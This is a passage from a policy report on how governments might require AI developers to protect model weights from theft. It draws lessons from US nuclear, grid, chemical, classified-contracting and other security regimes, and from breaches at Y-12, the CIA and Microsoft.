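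The federal-use option works more like the Pentagon's purchasing rules. The White House budget office would issue a policy, and a developer would need authorisation before agencies could use its models. The developer would have to meet the equivalent of SL1 to SL3 for ordinary personal or financial data, and SL5 for Secret and Top Secret data. On paper, this is stricter than the mandate, whose standards would aim for roughly SL3 and SL4. But no developer has yet shown that it can meet SL5, so the government would have to either go without frontier models for its most sensitive work or accept weaker security.

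The incentive may also be too small. Suppose federal contracts earn a developer $500 million a year, but the security they require slows a one-gigawatt site enough to cost the developer $850 million. The developer would be better off giving up the contracts. A developer that fell out with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in March, could also no longer be bound by the security requirements.

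Industry certification would not need politicians to act. Developers would form a body to write standards, choose auditors and publish the results, and members that failed to fix problems would lose their certificate. The companies know their own systems, so they might find cheaper ways to achieve the same protection. However, a body that depends on voluntary membership has reason to keep its standards low enough that nobody leaves. Mitch and colleagues note that successful industry schemes elsewhere relied on government-authorised powers, which no AI body has.

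The September accord falls somewhere between the last two options. It has outside auditors, as certification would, but no shared standard or public certificate, and it doesn't cover weights.

### The case against mandates

Security rules can cost small companies much more, relative to their size, than large ones. Mitch and colleagues report that businesses with fewer than 50 employees find the rules for defence contractors a significant barrier. Many have no security team, and they must keep paying for assessments, upgrades and training after the initial work. Some give up defence business altogether. A strict rule for AI could similarly protect the largest developers from competition.

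The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by varying its requirements with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This helps if small developers have less dangerous models. But if a company with 40 employees trains a frontier model, a thief can gain as much by stealing it as by stealing one from a company with 4,000. It would be better to base the requirements on the model and help small developers that can't afford to comply.

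A mandate could also slow American developers but not their Chinese rivals. Suppose the Americans are nine months ahead, and a mandate slows their research by 5 percent, so they lose about 0.6 months of progress a year. Suppose also that a theft would erase the whole lead, and the mandate cuts the annual risk of one from 20 to 10 percent. That saves 0.9 months a year on average, which leaves the country slightly better off. If research slows by 10 percent instead, the loss is 1.2 months and the country is worse off. Rivals can also narrow the gap through distillation, which a rule about weights wouldn't prevent.

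This is a good argument against imposing SL5 on every developer, but it's much less convincing against SL3, which would disrupt research far less. It also depends on the assumption that only speed matters. Someone more worried about criminals getting a dangerous model may accept a smaller lead in exchange for a lower risk of theft.

Rules also become outdated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ in two years. After that, an equally capable model would fall below RAND's top threshold. Specific safeguards can become outdated just as quickly. For example, a fixed bandwidth cap would offer less protection if thieves found better ways to compress weights.

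A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying a result, such as keeping state-backed thieves from copying the weights, and letting developers choose the means. But an inspector can't check whether a company would achieve that result as easily as whether it uses hardware keys. NIST is trying to develop standards faster by publishing early drafts, which risks fixing a method before anyone knows whether it is the best one. RAND's proposed mandate therefore combines a list of basic controls with broader goals for the most capable models.

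Mitch and colleagues also worry that companies would treat government standards as a checklist and do the minimum. That could happen, but the minimum may still be an improvement. Removing unnecessary access to model weights would make them safer even if the developer did it reluctantly.

### Lack of will or disagreement about the risk

A politician who votes against a mandate may think it would do more harm than good, and more evidence might settle that disagreement. A politician who lacks political will, by contrast, accepts that the mandate would be beneficial overall but won't confront the companies, spend the time or accept the blame if something goes wrong.

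A mandate is worth having if

Δp × H > C

where Δp is how much it reduces the yearly chance of theft, H the harm a theft would do, and C the yearly cost of the mandate. If a mandate costs $5 billion a year and lowers the chance by ten percentage points, it pays for itself when a theft would do more than $50 billion of harm. A senator who puts the harm at $20 billion should vote against it, and one who puts it at $200 billion should vote for it. A senator who accepts the $200 billion figure can still vote no in good faith, but only by arguing that the mandate would prevent fewer thefts or cost more.

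Some opposition to AI regulation comes from doubt about the risk. Trump has dismissed the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". Someone who thinks it is a hoax has little reason to regulate against it. But China could steal a valuable American model whether or not AI could ever take over, and the administration appears to take foreign access seriously. Its agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, and its Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's exports. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed action against some form of model theft.

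The danger of foreign theft is less disputed than most risks from AI, and the disagreement is largely over whether the government should compel American companies to guard against it. Those who trust the market can point out that developers already spend money protecting their weights, though developers may not take into account the harm a theft would do to everyone else when they decide how much to spend.

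The White House could have tested the companies' willingness with almost no political risk by adding a sentence about weights to the September accord. It had a precedent from 2023, and the same companies were prepared to accept outside audits. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or someone objected. The burden on small firms and the time it takes to pass a law can't explain the omission. It suggests that weight theft ranked low among the administration's concerns about AI that month, despite its worries about China.

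Europe has passed a general requirement but hasn't yet had to decide what to do about a large developer that falls short of it. Demanding that one company bring its insider protection up to SL3 by a fixed date, backed by a fine of 3 percent of revenue, would test political will much better than the law's existence does. If the company then complied within a year, without new technology or public money, it would probably mean that a lack of political pressure had been limiting security at that level.

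## How other industries were made to secure dangerous or sensitive assets

Owners of reactors, power lines and hospital records have also had reasons to spend less on security than the public might want. American authorities have tried for decades to change this, with mixed results. Mitch and colleagues compared eight compliance regimes, each made up of a set of security requirements and a body that checks and enforces them. (They say seven, but list eight.)

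Security regimes in other industries were created for three reasons. On the power grid, and among businesses that take payment cards, one careless company can cause trouble for all the others. At a reactor or a chemical plant, a breach could kill people outside the company. The other regimes protect data that belongs to patients or the government. Security gaps were more common where the body in charge, the requirements, the inspections or the enforcement was weak.

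### Nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power plants and requires their owners to defend them against a hypothetical attack called the design basis threat. The threat specifies the number of attackers, their training and weapons, and the size of any vehicle bomb. The details are secret, but *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, published by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), describes the attackers as a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives.

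The NRC wrote the first version of the design basis threat in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a driver's intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered plants to improve guard training, access checks and defensive strategies, according to NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). In April 2003 it revised the threat to include more attackers, more weapons and a bigger bomb.

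Plant owners had until 29 October 2004, about 18 months, to put new defences in place. They have to be able to detect attackers early, delay them with barriers and get armed guards into position before the attackers reach vital equipment. The rules require at least ten armed responders. The owners pay for these defences and employ the guards, directly or through a contractor.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the industry's own estimates of the cost in its review *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). GAO also reported the NRC's official estimate for the permanent 2009 rule that followed the orders. The averages in the table assume 65 sites, the number operating in 2006.

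| Measure | Whose estimate | Initial cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All upgrades from September 2001 to early 2006 | Industry | Over $1.2 billion in total, or about $18 million per site | – |
| The 2009 security rule | NRC | $116 million, or $1.8 million per site | $39 million, or $0.6 million per site |
| Defence against one proposed weapon | Industry | $1 million to $7 million per site | Up to $2 million per site |
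| Defence against a violent insider | Industry | $2 million to $8 million per site | $5 million per site |

The industry had a reason to estimate high, because it was arguing against the last two measures. Even so, the average site's upgrades cost less than a fifth of the $100 million assumed earlier for one developer to reach SL3, though the nuclear figures are in dollars of 20 years ago. The owners paid for the upgrades once the NRC required them.

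NRC inspectors check whether each plant follows its security plan. They also stage force-on-force tests, in which a mock attack team tries to reach and disable vital equipment. Before 2001, each plant faced one about every eight years, and the attackers often included the plant's own guards. The NRC now tests each site every three years, with specially trained attackers and advisers from US Special Operations Command, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* reports that Congress made the three-year interval a legal requirement in 2005.

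If a plant falls short, the NRC can fine the owner, publish the violation, or suspend or revoke the licence. Losing the licence is a serious threat because nobody can run a reactor without one.

### Bargaining over the attacker

The NRC's new tests found weaknesses. GAO's auditors watched a test at one plant whose ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". At another test, they saw a lapse that may have given the guards advance knowledge of the attack. By the end of March 2006, some 17 months after the owners' deadline, the NRC had tested only 27 of the 65 sites, according to GAO.

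A bigger problem was how the NRC decided what kind of attack the industry had to defend against. While its threat specialists were still analysing the intelligence, they asked the industry what it could reasonably defend against. They then reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped several weapons it had objected to. The commissioners removed two more weapons that the specialists had wanted to keep. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other in captured terrorist training videos.

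NRC officials said these changes came from further analysis, not from the industry's objections. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what private guards can reasonably handle, but criticised them for having no explicit criteria for judging this. The Department of Energy, which guards comparable sites of its own, included weapons that the NRC left out. A plant can therefore pass a strict inspection even if the standard is too low.

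The commissioners also softened the requirement on insiders. The industry said it could find no cost-effective defence against an employee who joins an attack. At its estimate of $5 million per site, the total would have been $325 million a year, more than eight times the yearly cost of the entire 2009 rule. The commissioners instead let plants rely on making such an employee less likely, through background checks, drug tests, psychological evaluations and annual reviews by supervisors. Anthropic's security claim also excludes the best-placed insiders, so this problem seems difficult in both industries.

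US nuclear plants don't have to defend themselves against an "enemy of the United States", which includes foreign governments. The exemption dates from 1967, when officials were considering a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. People who want AI developers to be "as secure as a nuclear plant" are asking for less than SL5 in this respect, because SL5 is meant to stop foreign governments.

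### Loosening the nuclear rules in 2026

In April the NRC approved a new inspection programme, described in its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), that uses about half the resources of the previous one. Plants will do more to develop the mock attacks, though the NRC still has to approve the scenarios.

NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from June, goes further. It would:

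- drop the minimum of ten armed responders
- let plants rely partly or entirely on police or other outside forces, with the NRC's prior approval if they rely on them entirely
- halve the number of tactical drills from four a year to two
- require each guard to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year

Each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also covers drug testing and spent-fuel storage, would save the industry and the agency $45 million to $52 million a year. That is more than the expected annual cost of the 2009 rule, before adjusting for inflation.

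The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of nuclear security, argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that police might arrive late and lack the training to fight such attackers. It adds that plants would no longer have to prevent some attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC replies that the existing rules reflect old threats and technology, and that modern sensors can do work that once needed floodlights and clear ground. It says current plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent serious damage to the reactor core. The critics welcome one part of the proposal, which would tighten protection against theft of a type of fuel that could be useful in making a weapon.

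Better sensors are a good reason to drop a rule about lighting, but they can't replace a guard who has to stop an intruder. The proposal also responds to a presidential order from May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners. The owners had followed the existing rules for years, so they could evidently afford them. UCS's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* claims that over the past decade the industry had already persuaded the NRC to undo some of the post-2001 improvements.

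The proposal was probably not yet final in early October, when FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported that the NRC called a different rule its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The agency is also losing experienced staff, and the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs. Staff losses can remove much of a regulator's ability to inspect even if the law stays the same.

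### Classified contracting

Private companies build many of the government's most secret weapons and computer systems. To do so, they have to join the National Industrial Security Program, which an executive order created in January 1993 to extend the government's own rules to contractors. Security therefore didn't depend on persuading companies that a theft would hurt them.

The programme's manual gives contractors detailed instructions for handling Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information. DCSA investigates people for clearances and reviews contractors' procedures. It can withdraw a company's clearance, which ends the company's classified work. Someone who deliberately mishandles secrets can go to prison. Contractors pay for their own guards, secure rooms and training, though they presumably recover some of the cost in the prices they charge.

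One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules were easier to follow because they left little room for doubt. Others found them too rigid. The burden keeps some small companies out of defence work. This is the regime's clearest failure in RAND's comparison, and it concerns who can take part more than how well the secrets are protected. (Break-ins at government agencies that follow similar rules are a separate test, covered in the next section.)

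Other regulators also rely on the manual. The NRC has its own rules for nuclear companies that hold classified information, and its June proposal would replace the parts that duplicate the manual with references to it. An agency securing AI developers could likewise refer to the manual for staff clearances and secure rooms, and write new rules only for what it doesn't cover, such as limits on a server's output.

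The programme is good evidence that private companies can work under strict security for years. Their employees accept locked rooms, background investigations and limits on what they can tell colleagues. But a company that dislikes the rules can decline classified work. A frontier developer with millions of ordinary customers could decline it too, unless the government made the rules a condition of developing the model.

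### The electric grid

In 1965, a failure that began in Ontario cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry created the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Utilities share electricity when demand is high, so a utility that neglects its equipment can cause blackouts for its neighbours.

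For about 40 years NERC, the electricity industry's own body, had no legal power to make utilities follow its standards, and some didn't fully comply. NERC itself asked Congress for that power. In 2003 the grid suffered its largest blackout, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 then allowed NERC to penalise companies that broke the rules.

NERC still drafts the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission now approves them and helps enforce them. Ten of the standards protect critical equipment from physical attacks and hackers. They apply to companies that generate or transmit power in bulk, which pay for the work and probably pass much of the cost on to customers.

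Mandatory rules can still leave gaps. In 2019, GAO found that the cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. When an industry writes its own rules, the people writing them know the equipment, but they also have to follow the rules they write.

In RAND's comparison, the history of the power grid is the best evidence for the argument that competition discourages companies from paying for security unless their rivals must pay too. If only one utility pays for protection, it has higher costs than its neighbour and is still exposed to the neighbour's mistakes. If both have to pay, the careful utility is no longer at a disadvantage. AI developers depend on one another less directly, since a theft from one doesn't shut down the others, but a careful developer can still lose its lead because of a rival's weak security.

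### Chemical plants

More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. The federal government created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to keep attackers from sabotaging these facilities or stealing dangerous chemicals. It acted on the possibility of a catastrophe rather than waiting for one at a chemical plant.

The rules applied only to facilities that held certain quantities of listed chemicals. Each facility had to assess its weaknesses and write a plan to meet 18 objectives, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computers, but it could choose its own methods. For example, a university might lock and monitor the one building where it kept a dangerous chemical instead of fencing the whole campus, which would cost more and protect less.

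The owners paid for the safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed the plans and sent inspectors, who generally gave a facility help and a timetable for fixing problems before resorting to punishment. CISA, part of the department, later ran the programme.

The programme failed in two different ways. First, the department didn't review or update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and some facilities thought the standards no longer applied to them. An official could have corrected this procedural failure at little cost. Second, the programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce the standards or run the terrorist-watchlist checks on staff described earlier. Plant owners now decide for themselves whether to keep the same guards and locks.

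The danger of the chemicals and the cost of the safeguards did not change when the authority expired. An AI security law with an expiry date could lapse in the same way, even if developers had already spent the money to comply. An expiry date does give Congress a chance to replace outdated rules, but only if it acts in time.

### Defence suppliers, cloud services, health records and payment cards

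The other four regimes failed mostly in how they checked compliance.

The Pentagon requires suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet its cybersecurity rules. At first it let them declare their own compliance. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of suppliers and found that some lacked basic measures such as multifactor authentication. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but they could have afforded multifactor authentication. Many suppliers now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

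FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, sets requirements at three levels according to the harm a breach could do. It struggled to process the growing number of applications, and some agencies, tired of waiting, used services it hadn't authorised. In those cases, slow approval weakened the security it was supposed to ensure. If a regulator had to approve the security plan for every new AI model, developers could also be tempted to go ahead without approval, particularly if a rival was about to release its own model.

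The Department of Health and Human Services enforces HIPAA's privacy and security rules for health records. More than a million organisations have to follow these rules, but the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 and at one point was just 60. If each investigator checked one organisation a week, 60 investigators would need over 300 years to check them all. When the department began auditing a sample of organisations instead of relying on self-assessment, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. It can fine organisations that break the rules, and it lists larger breaches on a public website that critics call the "wall of shame".

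Banks and card companies created their own standard after widespread card fraud. It has 12 requirements, and businesses can use other methods if they show that these work as well. In 2020, researchers found that some scanning tools used for certification missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses could get a certificate despite serious weaknesses. The signatories of the White House accord could have the same problem because they have agreed to outside audits but have no common testing method.

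### Which limit held each regime back

The last column is this report's inference from what went wrong in each case, and some of the choices are debatable. Mitch and colleagues don't sort the regimes by the limits used here.

| Regime | Main weakness | Limit that held it back most |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The NRC softened the threat that plants must resist, and now proposes looser rules | Political will, under pressure over cost |
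| Classified contracting | Small companies struggle to meet the rules | Money |
| Electric grid | Standards stayed voluntary for about 40 years | Political will |
| Chemical plants | Cyber guidance went out of date, then the legal authority expired | Political will, and before that procedure |
| Defence suppliers | Companies declared compliance without putting basic controls in place | Leadership |
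| Federal cloud services | Authorisations took too long | Procedure |
| Health records | Too few investigators for a million organisations | Money, at the regulator |
| Payment cards | Some scanners missed known weaknesses | Procedure, in private certification |

Political will appears as a limit most often among the regimes that protect against physical catastrophe. Lead times don't appear as a limit in any regime. Reactor owners had to rebuild their defences and hire guards, but they did so in about 18 months, using barriers, cameras and weapons that already existed. AI developers could adopt similar measures about as quickly, but not the redesigned accelerators that SL5 requires.

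In these industries, large companies mostly paid for security when they had to, but small contractors sometimes couldn't afford it. The health regulator didn't have enough staff to check who had complied. A grant to a rich AI developer would address neither problem. Funding inspectors might be more useful, and much cheaper.

There is some risk of reading too much into these eight cases, because the table includes only industries that had enough political support to get a regime. The regimes' designs also reflect political bargains, so RAND doesn't offer them as best practice.

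RAND couldn't tell which regime produces the best security, because too little public data exists on how well the organisations under each one protect themselves. The nuclear regime has the most demanding tests, but the NRC keeps the detailed results secret. Health regulators publish many breaches, which makes health care look worse than an industry that reports nothing. The comparison is more reliable on compliance, since independent audits of hospitals and defence suppliers found failures that self-assessment had missed.

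### How weights differ from reactors, warheads and records

Security rules depend on the physical properties of what they protect, and weights have an unusual combination.

| Asset | Can a thief copy it and leave the original? | Who uses it every day? | How often does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | No | Trained operators at one site | Rarely |
| Nuclear warhead | No | Almost nobody | Rarely |
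| Classified documents | Yes | Cleared staff | New ones appear constantly |
| Health and payment records | Yes | Large numbers of staff, often over networks | Constantly |
| Model weights | Yes | Researchers, and customers through a service | Every few months |

Weights resemble nuclear material in the harm they might do, but people handle them more like health records. The nuclear regime is therefore a better guide to how much to spend on protecting weights than to how to protect them. Hospitals and card companies also have to guard data that computers read all day, but their rules aren't meant to stop a foreign intelligence service.

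Someone who steals a warhead has to get into the site and out again with the weapon. NRC officials see this as one reason theft takes more capable attackers than sabotage, since saboteurs willing to die only have to get in. A thief who copies weights over a network doesn't have to enter the site, so the guards may never see the thief, and a later check of the storage room would find nothing missing.

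The nuclear sequence of detection, delay and response can still work for model weights, though in a different form. A cap on outgoing data replaces the fence, slowing a theft to give defenders time to respond. As with a fence, the delay is useless if nobody notices the theft while it is happening.

Daily use creates a second difficulty. Reactor operators cannot carry off the reactor they run, but a researcher who needs direct access to weights can often copy them. Classified contracting offers some useful methods, such as clearances, two-person rules and dividing information among teams. A contractor's engineer usually has to read a secret design to work on it, whereas most researchers can use a model without holding its weights.

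The pace of change in AI is harder to deal with. The NRC issued its orders soon after September 2001 but published the permanent rule in March 2009, seven and a half years later. A developer that releases a new model every four months would release 22 models in that time. If inspectors tested its security every three years, as they do at nuclear plants, it could release nine models between tests. The systems that hold the weights change less often, so inspectors could test those instead and return whenever the developer adds a data centre or changes how staff gain access. The nuclear example also suggests that a regulator should be able to issue urgent orders while it works on a permanent rule.

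Weights are also easy to move. A nuclear licence covers a reactor at a known place, whereas a developer can copy its model to another company's data centre in hours. Licensing one building would do little to protect weights that are also stored on a rented server elsewhere, so the rules would have to cover every usable copy and bind the cloud provider as well.

AI should be much easier to regulate in one respect, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with 65 nuclear sites and a million health organisations. If there were six developers, a team of 60 investigators, the number that couldn't keep up with HIPAA enforcement, would provide ten for each. With so few companies, inspectors could get to know each one's systems well, although they might also become too friendly with the people they inspect.

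There has also been no public disaster involving model weights like those that helped create or strengthen several of these regimes. Millions of people lost power in 1965 and 2003, the attacks of September 2001 were seen around the world, and customers notice when someone spends their money. If a government quietly copies a model's weights, the victim may never know. Congress can act without such an event, as it did for chemical plants, but it later let the authority for that regime expire.

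## Breaches at organisations that had money and authority

A nuclear weapons plant, an intelligence agency and one of the world's richest companies all suffered serious breaches between 2012 and 2023. None clearly lacked money or the authority to decide how to protect its own property. Each breach led to an official inquiry that could question staff and examine records, so we can see which safeguards failed and who could have fixed them.

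### The Y-12 nuclear weapons complex

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy (DOE), which sets its own security rules instead of following those for civilian plants. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012 and had long been known as one of the country's most secure sites.

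Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what happened to each layer of protection:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Alarms | Several went off, but no guard went promptly to look |
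| Fixed camera covering the area | It had been out of service for about six months |
| Another detection feature | It wasn't working, and nobody knew for how long |
| Movable camera | It showed the trespassers, but the guard operating it didn't notice them |
| Guards inside the building | One silenced an alarm without looking outside, and guards took the hammering on the wall for maintenance work |
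| First guard to arrive | The guard took a phone call in the car and noticed the trespassers only when they walked up and "surrendered" |

Y-12 already owned most of what it needed to stop the trespassers. But it ranked its cameras one step below "critical", so repairs could wait, while Pantex, a similar plant in Texas, ranked its own as critical. NNSA officials said comparable sites repaired critical equipment in less than 24 hours, though the inquiry didn't verify this.

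Y-12 spent $150 million a year on security, or about $75 million during the six months the stationary camera was broken. Within a day of the break-in, officials had reclassified the cameras as critical, and repairs soon followed. The delay therefore had little to do with the price of a camera or the time needed to fix one.

Responsibility was harder to assign. One contractor ran the plant and its security equipment, while another employed the guards. Federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but some believed that a new system of contractor governance stopped them from demanding repairs as long as the contractor had a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to check. NNSA based its high ratings of the site's security on quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

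Some officials also blamed tight budgets. They said NNSA had left out an extra barrier around the building to save money, although another official said the building didn't need it. After NNSA told Y-12 in December 2011 to plan for less security funding, the guard contractor stopped its nightly interior patrols. Maintenance workers also had to install equipment for an $85 million security upgrade, so repairs to the existing equipment fell further behind. The inquiry mainly blamed poor maintenance, weak oversight and unjustified confidence, but it also told NNSA to check whether the site had enough resources.

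### Changes at Y-12

Guards involved in the incident soon lost their jobs, rank or pay, the guard company's leaders at Y-12 had to leave, and three federal security officials moved to other posts, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Federal officials recommend WSI contract termination, extend B&W Y-12 contract* (2012). NNSA put the guards under the company that ran the plant, so that one contractor was responsible for both people and equipment. That company lost $12.2 million in fees over the breach but still earned $35.9 million for the year, according to Huotari's *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million* (2013).

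Changing how people worked took longer. A month after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of the next day's test for guards in a guard-force official's patrol vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. The same office had already reported in 2004 that guards at Y-12 may have seen the scenarios for a performance test in advance.

NNSA also struggled to decide how to supervise its sites. GAO found that it had brought back DOE security rules it had earlier replaced, started and then dropped an inspection programme, and reorganised its headquarters security office twice. According to GAO, some NNSA officials described the period after the breach as "chaotic" or "dysfunctional". Firing people and mending cameras took weeks, but when GAO reported in 2014, NNSA still lacked the clear long-term plan that its own task force had called for in 2012.

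### The CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them in spring 2016, and called it the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force could say only that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the network that held the tools kept too few records of what its users did.

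The CIA already had software to monitor users' activity on its main computer network, but not on the network where its Center for Cyber Intelligence developed hacking tools. On that second network, staff shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools weren't divided into compartments, users could access old data indefinitely, and there were no effective controls on removable drives.

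The network had still passed its certification and met every CIA requirement in force at the time, so an auditor checking compliance would have approved it.

The task force found that no single officer had the power to ensure that all of the CIA's systems were secure, so nobody was accountable when one was insecure. For years, parts of the agency had run their own systems outside the control of the central technology staff because they wanted speed and special functions. The task force didn't blame the centre's current managers, most of whom had arrived after the theft.

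The centre had put building new tools ahead of protecting those it already had. The task force traced this to a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security".

The task force attributed the slow spread of monitoring to "resource choices and cultural resistance", so money played some part here too. The cost of the missing safeguards isn't in the public excerpts, and the CIA's budget is classified. But the agency had already bought monitoring for its main network, so it had at least decided the technology was worth paying for there.

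The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. That folder had stronger protection, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to copy. This is encouraging for anyone protecting a large file of model weights, though the task force couldn't separate the effect of the folder's size from that of its stronger protection.

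The CIA has published little about what it changed. The excerpts became public only in 2020, after they had appeared as evidence in a court case and Senator Ron Wyden had obtained them from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”* reports that Wyden thought the agency was still behind on good practice. He complained about three years after the theft came to light, but his complaint is weak evidence about any improvements the CIA kept secret.

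### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems used to prove that a login was genuine. As with model weights, a thief can copy such a key without removing it.

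The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The Board, which brought together government officials and private experts, identified a series of failures:

1. Microsoft had automated the replacement of old keys in its login system for businesses, but not in the older system for consumers.
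2. In 2021, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after a major outage linked to the manual process. The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it that March.
3. No automatic alert told staff that old keys were still active.
4. A flaw let a consumer key open business and government accounts.
5. Microsoft had no alarm that caught the forged logins.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first. Its security staff had built their own alert using detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought.

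Microsoft couldn't tell the Board how or when the hackers had got the key. Its investigators pursued 46 theories, but Microsoft hadn't kept the records they needed. In September 2023, it published what it called the most probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

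The Board blamed a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". Microsoft could afford the missing safeguards, and other large cloud companies already had controls that could have blocked or detected the intrusion. The Board therefore addressed its first recommendation to Microsoft's chief executive and directors and urged them to hold senior managers accountable. It also suggested delaying new features until security had improved substantially.

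### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft closed the hackers' route between 24 June and 3 July 2023. It revoked the stolen key, fixed the flaw that had let the key unlock business accounts, and replaced other signing keys. Repairing the rest of the company's security has taken much longer.

In November 2023, before the Board reported, Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a companywide programme to rebuild its defences. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Microsoft didn't give a cost in dollars, but at $500,000 per engineer per year, the figure assumed earlier for security specialists, the work would have cost about $15.6 billion. Some of those engineers would probably have done similar work anyway, so the extra cost may be much lower.

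The bill is also a poor guide to what an AI developer would have to pay. Microsoft has more than a billion customers and consumer login systems designed over 20 years ago. The leading AI developers are mostly younger and have fewer products, but a company that puts off security while it grows will have more to repair later.

Microsoft's latest results, from its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), show that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. The programme had just under 30 objectives in November 2025, so if that number hasn't changed much, roughly ten were less advanced.

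Some of the detailed figures have improved steadily. The table combines Microsoft's account of its position in November 2025 with its *Securing our future* (2026).

| Measure | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials isolated so that a thief can't use them to cross between systems | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Users and devices protected by logins that resist phishing | – | 99.6% | 99.97% |
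| Automatic detections of suspicious activity | – | More than 250 | More than 350 |

By November 2025, Microsoft had also moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign business logins to confidential computing and put 72 percent of its services on a standard log format. Both changes address weaknesses the Board found. However, the 2023 hackers needed only one key, so protecting 95 percent of the machines doesn't necessarily remove 95 percent of the risk.

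These figures are Microsoft's own, and they measure how widely it has installed safeguards, not how well those resist attack. Outside opinion is mixed. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he saw "significant effort" to fix old systems. Thurrott was more sceptical in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, because Microsoft had kept developing its main products, whereas it had stopped during a security push in 2002. In January 2024, two months after the initiative began, Microsoft disclosed that another group, which the US government has linked to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. That was too early to judge the programme, but it showed how much remained to be done.

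The initiative is also evidence that time can limit security even when a company has money and its leaders have made security a priority. After 32 months, Microsoft had met the target for only a small share of its objectives. An AI developer that decides to secure all its systems after a theft may need years to finish, even if it closes the thief's route within days.

### What money and authority can't do

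All three organisations lacked a safeguard that was already in use at a related site or system. Pantex treated its cameras as critical equipment, the CIA monitored users on its main network, and Microsoft replaced keys automatically in its business system. The organisations knew how to do the work but hadn't made sure it was done everywhere. This suggests a failure of leadership or internal procedure more than a lack of technology or funds.

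Authority didn't help much when nobody used it. The government owned Y-12, but its officials thought they couldn't order repairs. The CIA could set rules for its own networks, but it hadn't given any one person the power to enforce them on every system. Microsoft's executives could have insisted on replacing old keys, but other work took priority.

Money and authority still matter. Y-12 lost patrols when it expected budget cuts, and Microsoft needed thousands of engineers, and authority over them, to repair its systems. A company with too little money or authority might suffer far more breaches than these organisations did.

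An invented example shows why these cases can't settle how much money matters. Suppose there are 100 organisations with equally valuable secrets:

| | Number | Chance of a breach | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Poorly funded | 20 | 50% | 10 |

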